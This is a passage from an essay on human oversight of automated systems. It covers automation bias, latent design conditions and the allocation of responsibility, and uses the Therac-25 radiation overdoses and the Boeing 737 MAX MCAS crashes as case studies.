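The pharmacist's program appeared to be running normally, so she had to detect an error rather than take over from a broken machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats taking over as the least demanding form of human oversight and detecting a system's errors as a harder one. An operator can fail to detect errors in two ways. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite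 evidence against it. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it seems reliable. It overlaps with automation bias, and some researchers would combine the two. Complacency is a problem of attention and can occur with a machine that gives no advice, such as an autopilot. Automation bias concerns how people reach a decision, and it can lead someone to discount evidence they have seen because it conflicts with the machine's output. Both terms may apply when an operator misses a fault that the machine did not report.

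The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested whether people miss more when they have an aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes the experiment. Eighty students completed eight short simulated flights in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

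Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, whereas students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these rates as 41% and 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aided students thought the aid was fallible, estimating on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

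Students with the aid still did better than those without it, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7. But a student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' supervision added less than one correct response, even though they had perfect information available. They caught nearly half of the aid's 12 mistakes but made almost as many new ones on events it had handled correctly.

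Professional pilots can make the same kind of error. *Aviation Today* describes a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a program also made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

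A high rate of such errors does not show that every operator who makes one is careless. The students could check the aid by looking at another part of the same screen, but the pharmacist had no time to check. Calling her approval automation bias would blame her psychology for a limit the hospital had set.

### Warnings, training and accountability

An easy response to automation bias is to tell people to be careful. Skitka's team tested several versions of this on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference. Adding a co-pilot did not help either, although the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems and could not give the instruments their full attention.

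Training helped a little, depending on what it covered. Students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, not a statistically significant improvement. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number to 2.59. None of this training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. A designer who adds a reminder to check may therefore do little to prevent errors, even if the reminder later makes the operator look more at fault.

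Accountability has worked better, but only in some studies. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, then imposed accountability on airline pilots and found no significant effect. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported a similar link among students and pilots.

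Feeling accountable may make people check, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so being accountable to an experimenter may add little. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more wrong instructions (0.66). However, they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their mistakes to themselves.

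If accountability works, it gets people to use information they already have, but it would not give the pharmacist the patient's weight when the screen doesn't show it.

### Showing doubt, and looking at many cases

A designer could help operators decide where to spend their limited time by displaying how certain each recommendation is. Gaube and colleagues say that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight. Such a display could have helped the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, whose equipment had already switched to a less reliable way of finding the ship's position. It would probably not have helped the pharmacist, because nothing in her program checked the units and so the program had no basis for marking the overdose as doubtful. A separate test of the input, such as comparing the weight with the patient's age and height, would be more likely to catch this kind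 of mistake. A confidence figure can also become one more piece of advice that people follow without checking.

Some mistakes are easier to find by looking at many cases together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs in real time from those who watch how a system performs over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign it. The pharmacist could not tell from one dose that the hospital stored weights in pounds, but anyone who looked at a week of the program's calculations would have seen an average adult weight of perhaps 170 kilograms.

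The hospital and the company could each have assigned someone to do that, whereas the pharmacist could not have done it from her queue.

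## The argument that lost control moves failure into design

The pharmacist could not reliably have caught the overdose, but the company could have prevented it months earlier. Her case is one instance of a general argument about cognitive automation:

1. An operator can stop a fault only by noticing it, understanding it and acting in time.
2. Cognitive automation makes all three harder.
3. Some faults that operators used to catch therefore now get through.
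4. Those faults date from earlier, when people chose the system's requirements, data, thresholds and screens and made assumptions about what the operator would do.
5. Design therefore settles a larger share of failures than before.

These five steps are all about causes. Concluding that designers should answer for more of the harm also requires the moral premise that responsibility should follow the power to prevent harm. Someone could accept all five steps and reject that premise, arguing that the pharmacist took a job that includes checking doses and should answer for what she approves.

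### Active failures and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how early decisions lead to later accidents. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he separated active failures from what he later called latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act with an immediate effect, committed by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or train driver. A latent condition is a weakness created earlier that goes unnoticed until something triggers it. Reason thought latent conditions came mostly from designers, senior decision-makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff.

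The pharmacist's approval was an active failure. The missing unit check, the screen that hid the weight, and the one-minute pace were latent conditions. The missing check might have stayed harmless for years at a hospital that records weights in kilograms.

Reason compared latent conditions to germs that a body carries without harm until stress or some other factor sets off a disease. He argued that nobody can foresee every trigger, but people who know the system and have access to it can look for its weaknesses in advance. If he is right, people who are far from an accident when it happens may have had the most power to prevent it.

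His later image, in *Human error* (2000), became known as the Swiss cheese model. A system has several layers of defence, each with holes that open, close and move, and harm usually occurs only when the holes in many layers line up. The company's testing and the pharmacist's review are two such layers. In this model, cognitive automation widens the holes in the operator's layer, so a hole in an earlier layer is more likely to lead to harm.

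The Swiss cheese diagram is imprecise. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed it to safety professionals without its labels, and they interpreted its parts differently. Reason said his comparison of latent conditions to germs was far from a workable theory, and would fail if people could identify those conditions only after an accident. Designers would then also lack the knowledge that blame usually requires.

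Reason's main figures came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. It classed 52% of the causes as human performance problems and 33% as design deficiencies. Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. This roughly matches counting only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems. Including lack of knowledge or training, which made up another 18% of those problems, would raise the operators' share to about 18% of all causes. After an accident, people may dispute whether the operators or those who trained them are responsible for that lack.

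British evidence also supports this. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers 34 incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), the primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44% of them and faulty design or implementation in another 15%. But HSE chose incidents in which a control system had failed, and its analysis dates from 1995. In a much broader set of 523 worker deaths, Safe Work Australia linked only 63, or 12%, to unsafe design. None of these studies compared the same work before and after automation. They show that design can cause a large share of the problems, as Bainbridge remarked in 1983, but they can't show that automation increased that share.

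### One fault in every copy

Suppose 100 hospitals calculate doses by hand, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, an average of one hospital a day makes an error, and the chance that all 100 do so on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Now suppose all 100 use the same program, which has a 1% chance of being wrong everywhere on a given day. The average is still one hospital a day, but every hospital has an error on about one day in 100.

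Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts of a system fail together for a single reason. A second check, the usual remedy, does not prevent it. If two pharmacists each miss one error in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one error in 10,000. But a second copy of the program adds no protection, because it will also read 132 pounds as 132 kilograms.

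Operators' errors are not wholly independent either. Pharmacists who use the same screen at the same pace are likely to miss the same overdoses. Reason described this as one "type" of failure producing many "tokens". Poor training, for example, can lead to many different unsafe acts, and correcting it could prevent them all. He thought it futile to address the acts one by one. When operators share an error, it can often be explained by choices made by whoever designed their tools or organised their work, so this qualification mostly supports the argument.

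Copying also has advantages. The company can correct the units fault once and send the correction to every hospital, whereas a hospital has to retrain each pharmacist. And a fault in every copy does harm only where something triggers it, in this case at hospitals that store weights in pounds.

### A larger share of a smaller total

An increase in design's share of failures does not mean that automation has made anyone less safe. Suppose that a group of hospitals has 100 dosing failures a year and then installs a program that does most of the calculating:

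| Source of failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 80 | 6 |
| Design | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |
| Design's share | 20% | 80% |

Design's share of the failures has quadrupled, but the total has fallen by 70. The share would have risen even if design failures had fallen from 20 to 15, because operator errors fell much faster. So the share can't be used to judge whether the hospitals should have bought the program. It is more useful for deciding what to fix next. Halving the remaining design failures would prevent 12 failures a year, twice as many as eliminating every remaining operator error.

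The table also shows a gap in the argument. When more design faults get through, design's share rises only if operators' own errors don't grow in the same proportion. Those errors usually become less frequent because the operator does less, but automation also creates new chances for error. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a crew in the southern hemisphere who entered their starting position into an automatic navigator as a northern latitude. Neither the crew nor the navigator detected the mistake until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back.

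Aviation's record looks a little like the table. In the mid-1970s, American airliners began to carry a device that warns crews when they are about to fly into the ground. Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in such crashes, although pilots complained about false alarms. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) also found a sharp decline, along with a new class of accidents and incidents that arose from interactions between crews and automation. Overall accident rates in American air transport meanwhile held steady or fell.

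Some accidents fit more than one row of such a table, so two careful analysts could classify the same accident differently. Wiener and Curry describe a Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, that had just taken off from Los Angeles. It carried a device that detects a loss of engine power and automatically turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, partly so that the crew won't shut down the wrong engine in a hurry. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device acted on the right-hand engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. The crew made the error that the device was meant to prevent, but a broken part had set the device off, and unwanted activations were not unusual on this type of aircraft, which counts against the design.

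### The faults that operators still catch

Defenders of operators can reply that people still stop many faults. Billings wanted to keep pilots central largely because they can cope with failures that designers never imagined, such as the catastrophic engine failure on a DC-10 over Iowa in 1989. He also thought that computers could respond well to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains, which was truer in 1991 than it is now. Later research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that pilots regularly face failures and malfunctions during normal flights.

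Accident statistics hide most of this work. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart et al., 2019) points out that analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to justify a smaller role for pilots. But there is little data on what pilots do to make routine flights go well. If a dosing program makes 1,000 errors and pharmacists catch 950 of them, the injury records will contain only the other 50, and each will name a pharmacist who approved the dose.

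Frequent rescues are compatible with the argument, as the same figures show. If a new screen reduces the share of errors that pharmacists catch from 95% to 90%, they still catch most of the 1,000 errors, but the number that reach patients doubles from 50 to 100. A small loss of control can matter a great deal when the operator was the last defence. Rescues are also more likely when the failure is obvious, such as an engine exploding.

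The objection has more force against the claim that cognitive automation always makes faults harder to stop. As the monitoring experiments suggested, how much control people lose depends partly on the design. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 design rules, several of them meant to help people detect, understand and adapt to events. One is to show data in context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to keep setting off a hospital alarm, but a nurse who can see the patient's usual rate will know that the threshold is unsuitable. Loss of control is therefore a common but not inevitable result of automating judgment. This strengthens the case against designers, since they often had an alternative.

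### Who put the fault there

When designers automate a decision, they make it in advance, as they did with the polyp detector's threshold. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 accelerating for takeoff at Denver. At about 150 knots, a false alarm indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. The crew abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. Wiener and Curry observe that if the choice had been automatic, it would have belonged to "some distant software designer".

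Even when the decision stays with the operator, earlier design choices can largely determine what the operator decides. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) note that people often neglect automation because of false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose that one prescription in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, and that an alarm catches 99% of these but also goes off for 5% of safe prescriptions. Every 1,000 prescriptions will then produce about one true alarm and 50 false ones. A pharmacist who learns to dismiss the alarm will be right about 98% of the time. When she dismisses a true one, investigators may report that she ignored a warning, although whoever set the threshold had made that very likely.

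That person need not work for the company that wrote the program. Hospitals often adjust alarm thresholds themselves. Of the British incidents, 20% were caused primarily by changes made after the system entered service, and another 15% by operation and maintenance. Reason attributed most of the nuclear root causes to maintenance or to managers' decisions. In a chapter on expertise and error in medicine, Cook and Woods place all such people at the "blunt end" of a system, away from the practitioners at its "sharp end". The blunt end includes designers and suppliers of technology, hospital administrators, nursing managers, regulators and insurance companies.

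This objection defeats the argument as stated, because the reasons for thinking that failures move away from the operator do not show that they all move to the designer. In the pharmacy, both the hospital's and the company's choices contributed to the overdose. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "automation abuse" for both kinds of decision, when designers automate functions and managers introduce the automation without due regard for how people will perform. The operator is then left with whatever has not been automated. A more defensible conclusion is that designers and deployers together determine a larger share of failures before the operator acts. Programs that learn from examples complicate even this conclusion, because they can acquire behaviour that nobody chose.

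Designers can also say that they had little freedom. Reason described how organisations divide limited money and time between production and safety. Spending on production brings quicker and more certain results than spending on safety, and managers may hear little about safety until something goes wrong. Some then defend themselves against the bad news by blaming careless operators for a poor record. A manager who is afraid of losing a contract may refuse a programmer's request for another month of testing.

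Such pressure can reduce a designer's blame, as the queue reduces the pharmacist's. Reason distinguishes a "person approach" to error, which blames individuals for forgetfulness or inattention, from a "system approach", which examines their working conditions. The distinction applies to programmers too, and blaming one careless programmer would repeat the mistake of blaming the pharmacist. But the manager who released the program, unlike the pharmacist, had a warning and could have delayed. If responsibility belongs to those who could have prevented the failure, it will often fall on whoever controlled the release date or the budget rather than on the programmer.

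### Giving the control back

Billings started from much the same mismatch between duty and power but drew a different conclusion. He took it as an axiom that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, which is also why American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority. From this he derived what he called human-centred automation, which is designed to work cooperatively with people. He reasoned that pilots must be in command because they are responsible, must be involved in the operation to command it, and must be informed about it to be involved. They must also be able to monitor the automation, since it can fail, and they can do this only if it normally behaves predictably. Billings thought the automation should also monitor the pilots, who are fallible too. Pilots should know what the automation is set to do, and it should have information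 about what they intend.

Both inferences assume that whoever is responsible for preventing harm should have the power to prevent it. The argument for blaming designers accepts the system's design as it is and shifts responsibility to them, while Billings kept responsibility with the operator and required the design to change. An FAA presentation (2020) frames the choice around whether the pilot is responsible for safety. If so, the pilot needs the right knowledge and skills, and the design must allow the pilot to intervene. If not, someone has to specify who is responsible and what that requires of the design.

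For the pharmacist, Billings's approach would require a screen that shows the weight and its units, enough time to check doubtful doses, and permission to hold a prescription without being penalized for slowing the queue. She would also need the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended. None of this requires less automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with the critics of the ten-step scale on this point.

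Full operator control is sometimes impossible, as in the failures Bainbridge described that leave only seconds to act. It can also be unwise, because operators who can override advice will sometimes reject good advice. Some airliners prevent pilots from flying outside limits that engineers have set. It is unfair to hold pilots responsible for where those limits are set when they cannot cross them, so in such cases at least some of the responsibility has to move to the designers.

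Blame can move to the designer or deployer only if they had the control and knowledge that blame requires. Investigators must also be able to find out who decided what, which in the pharmacy case depends on whether the tester's warning survived in the company's files. Without such evidence, clearing the operator may leave nobody to answer for the harm.

The worst arrangement is to leave both the responsibility and the design unchanged. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's concern that aviation is already close to this, because American rules hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight however much of it is automated. A company that defends itself by pointing to the pharmacist's approval is relying on her responsibility, so by Billings's reasoning it owed her the means to exercise that responsibility,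 and the hospital owed her the time to do so.

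## Two accidents traced to design: the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Investigators found serious design faults in both cases, but operators, hospitals, mechanics and regulators also had chances to prevent harm. What each could have done depended on what they knew at the time, and anyone who knows the outcome can easily overestimate how much that was (hindsight bias).

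### Software in place of interlocks

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, and eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada had one. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, then used a filter to even out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed much of the radiation, so X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron mode did. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at close to full strength.

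An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings were unsafe. On the Therac-25, AECL left many of these checks to software. A single programmer had developed the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion but did not justify the figure.

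At this stage only AECL could have prevented the accidents, and it knew how, because it had helped to build the Therac-20, which had the interlocks. They would probably have worked on the Therac-25 too. The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software fault that later killed two Therac-25 patients in Texas. At a University of Chicago centre that taught students on a Therac-20, the fault blew fuses whenever a new class started making unusual edits, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

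AECL also made the operator a weaker safeguard. When operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key repeatedly. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a fault the software classed as minor, the operator could press P to resume treatment, up to five times. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator later testified that most malfunctions did not involve patient safety, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

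### Six overdoses and the maker's replies

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The estimated overdoses were far larger:

| Place and date | What the staff saw | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | A patient who said the machine had burned her | 15,000–20,000 | The suspected fault was not possible |
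| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose", after each of five attempts | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Striped reddening of the skin | Unknown | Neither the machine nor the operator could have caused it |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54" and a very low dose | 16,500–25,000 | Possibly an electrical problem |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" again | Up to 25,000 | A software fault, once the hospital had reproduced it |
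| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | No dose beyond two small test exposures | 8,000–10,000 | A different software fault |

After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not, although something close to this had probably happened. The company had no procedure for following up suspected accidents, and it did not investigate even when the patient sued in November.

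The Hamilton operator kept pressing P because the screen indicated that the patient had received no dose and pressing P was standard practice. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

Canadian regulators doubted that this was enough. In November 1985 they asked AECL to add an independent check of the turntable's position and to make the machine end treatment after a dose-rate malfunction instead of letting the operator resume it. AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three and did not add the check. The regulators had the knowledge and legal power to force AECL to comply, but had not yet done so when the next patients were hurt.

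The staff at Yakima had much less information, largely because of AECL. They considered the trays that shaped the beam, and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. When they asked AECL, it ruled out an overdose and wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had already investigated an injury at Hamilton. The hospital's physicist later explained that the claimed improvement in safety had helped persuade the staff that the machine had not caused the injury.

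### An eight-second window

The operator at Tyler was an experienced typist. In March 1986 she typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, which showed the right settings and the words "beam ready". Inside the machine, the correction had only partly taken effect:

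1. The program had already set the beam for X-rays and begun adjusting several magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. It looked for changes only while adjusting the first magnet, so it missed her correction.
3. Another part of the program did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The cursor had already reached the bottom of the screen once, so the program treated the entry as complete. It never checked that the beam and the turntable matched.

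The patient received a beam at the strength used for X-rays, without the X-ray equipment in its path. The beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, and the screen showed that the machine had delivered only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. An AECL technician later testified that "Malfunction 54" meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The operator pressed P, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again while the patient was getting up to find help.

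Nothing on the operator's screen could have warned her before the first dose. Her typing skill made the fault more likely, because it occurred only when an operator finished the correction within eight seconds. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor in the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. If the hospital had kept both working, it might have spared him the second dose.

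AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they said the company knew of no overdoses. An outside firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose.

Hager, the hospital physicist, immediately stopped using the machine and worked with the operator until, within days, they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL had missed the problem since the previous summer, and its engineer reproduced the malfunction only after Hager told him to type quickly.

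AECL then told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable its contacts with tape. Its letter did not explain the defect or the danger, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required AECL to send another. AECL had still not installed its planned safety changes in January 1987, when a different fault injured another patient at Yakima. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable, which is when the operator happened to press "set". An AECL manager said the planned changes would have prevented the accident.

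A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. But few hospitals had the time or resources to assess a machine's safety design, and operators had no independent way to verify the dose. Leveson and Turner argue that whoever gives operators the job of checking software must also give them some means of detecting its errors. They also refuse to call the coding errors the cause of the accidents, because complex software will always contain another bug, and a more basic mistake was to build a machine in which one such error could kill.

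### How MCAS came to depend on pilots

On the 737 MAX, Boeing's assumptions about operators were written into the safety assessment. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed its safety. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked:

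1. MCAS could activate only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading was too high, it moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they stopped using the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

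One sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore set off MCAS again and again. To stop it completely, the pilots had to cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two other switches, and then adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice an unwanted movement and correct it. According to findings from Indonesia's final accident report, quoted by AirInsight (2019), Boeing expected them to respond within three seconds. Boeing therefore rated unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating did not require the detailed failure analysis that might have exposed the danger of using one sensor. Boeing discussed using both sensors but decided that the rating, which rested on its assumption about pilots, made this unnecessary.

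Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating the sensor failure that would set off MCAS. The pilots felt the nose drop and could see the trim wheel turn, but they did not get the other warnings that a bad sensor would cause. The Indonesian investigators found that the tests had never included MCAS moving the stabilizer to its 2.5-degree limit, although Boeing told the NTSB that they had. The investigators also faulted Boeing for not considering the combined effects of repeated activations.

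Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. One slow response does not show how airline crews would perform, but it was a good reason to test more crews under realistic conditions.

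The FAA could also have asked for better tests. Its guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, although a joint study with industry had warned in 2002 that methods for assessing human error in a design were inadequate. FAA specialists may also not have known that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds during development. The Indonesian report found that Boeing had not submitted the required documents. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing.

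### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. At takeoff the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side differed from those on the first officer's, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. Then MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

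The crew had no way of knowing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The system activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight. The pilots countered it each time until near the end, when their corrections became too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The Indonesian investigators found it understandable that the pilots took longer to respond than Boeing had assumed. As the force on the control column grew, the pilots first pulled back on it, and only then used the switches on the wheel. Boeing believed that pilots could overcome an activation with the column alone. But if they did not fully correct each activation, the force could build up until the column was no longer enough.

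On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to cut power to the stabilizer's motor for the rest of the flight. The directive gave later crews information the Lion Air crew had lacked, but it still relied on pilots to recognise the problem among several warnings. The FAA and Boeing now knew that one crew had failed to recognise it, yet the aircraft remained in service while Boeing changed the software. The FAA based its estimates of the risk on qualitative judgments, not quantitative data, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

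On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right one's. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cutoff switches and appear to have used them, as the directive required. But they had not fully corrected the stabilizer's position first, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. Judging by the flight data, they restored power about half a minute before the crash and briefly used the switches on the wheel. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

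### Evidence that points away from Boeing

Indonesia's report lists nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. Five concern Boeing's design, its assumptions, or missing guidance and alerts. The other four concern repair, maintenance and the crews. AVweb's *Lion Air* adds that the replacement sensor was 21 degrees out of calibration. Even with the faulty design, several people could have broken the chain:

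| What happened | Who could have stopped it | What they knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| A Florida repair shop miscalibrated the sensor | The repair shop | It could have found the error by checking its work |
| Mechanics installed the sensor the day before the crash | The mechanics | A proper test should have exposed the error, but investigators could not establish that they had done one |
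| The previous crew landed safely after MCAS activated | The captain of that flight | He knew that the column had shaken throughout and that he had cut power to the stabilizer's motor, but neither fact reached the log |
| The aircraft flew again the next morning | Lion Air's maintenance staff | They knew of some alerts, but the one for disagreeing sensors did not work on this aircraft |
| MCAS activated on flight 610 | The crew | They knew nothing of MCAS or the full trouble on the previous flight, but had a checklist that could have stopped it |

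The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the FAA revoked the repair shop's certificate. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators also criticised Lion Air for not grounding the aircraft, and the first officer for not following the checklist. The first officer had trouble handling the aircraft during training. The airline was partly responsible for his weaknesses, because it knew about them and still assigned him to fly.

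The previous crew's success shows that a crash was not inevitable, but they recognised the problem only after several activations, and their captain turned the power back on once before cutting it off for good. The NTSB found that the three crews who encountered the fault all responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but two crashes in three encounters are hard to reconcile with a safety assessment in which pilots were treated as highly reliable.

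The role of the Ethiopian crew is more disputed. The NTSB (2023) wrote that Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, said too little about human performance, and France's accident investigators also objected. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design. The French objection is unlikely to reflect loyalty to Boeing, since its main rival, Airbus, has its headquarters in France.

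The flight data give these critics some support, because the crew corrected the first MCAS movement only partly and apparently restored power to the motor despite the directive. But the data are also evidence against Boeing's assumption that pilots would handle this kind of failure without exceptional skill or strength. The NTSB's criticism of the Ethiopian report is compatible with the board's own findings in 2019, when its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it had examined Boeing's assumptions and had not analysed the pilots' actions.

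### How far the parallel goes

Neither company adequately tested what it expected of the operator. AECL said its software had 2,700 hours of "use", but that use did not reveal what happened when someone corrected an entry within eight seconds. AECL also let operators resume after a pause, so it relied on them to tell a harmless interruption from an overdose, although the screen could show both as too low a dose. But AECL relied on operators less explicitly than Boeing did. In its written analysis, AECL trusted the software much more than the operator, while Boeing used pilots' expected response to justify a cheaper safeguard.

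The operators also had different amounts of control. The pilots had switches that could stop MCAS, so it makes sense to ask whether they should have used the switches sooner or left them off. The Tyler operator had no comparable remedy for the first overdose. The pharmacist falls between them, because she has an effective hold button but cannot tell when she needs it.

Both manufacturers' excuses weakened as reports came in. Before the first injury, AECL could say it had not foreseen this particular fault, though it could have foreseen that software would sometimes fail. After the Hamilton accident, it knew of a serious overdose it could not explain, yet it still told other hospitals that overdoses were impossible. Boeing was in a similar position after the Lion Air crash, although it acknowledged the hazard and started work on a correction.

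Complying with the rules does not settle whether either design was acceptable. The FDA had required AECL only to show that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market. Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS met all certification requirements and that Boeing's assumptions followed industry guidelines. The House committee's staff concluded that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months were evidence of a flawed regulatory system. That shifts some of the responsibility to the regulator, but Boeing still knew things about its aircraft that the rules did not require it to test.

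### What regulators changed

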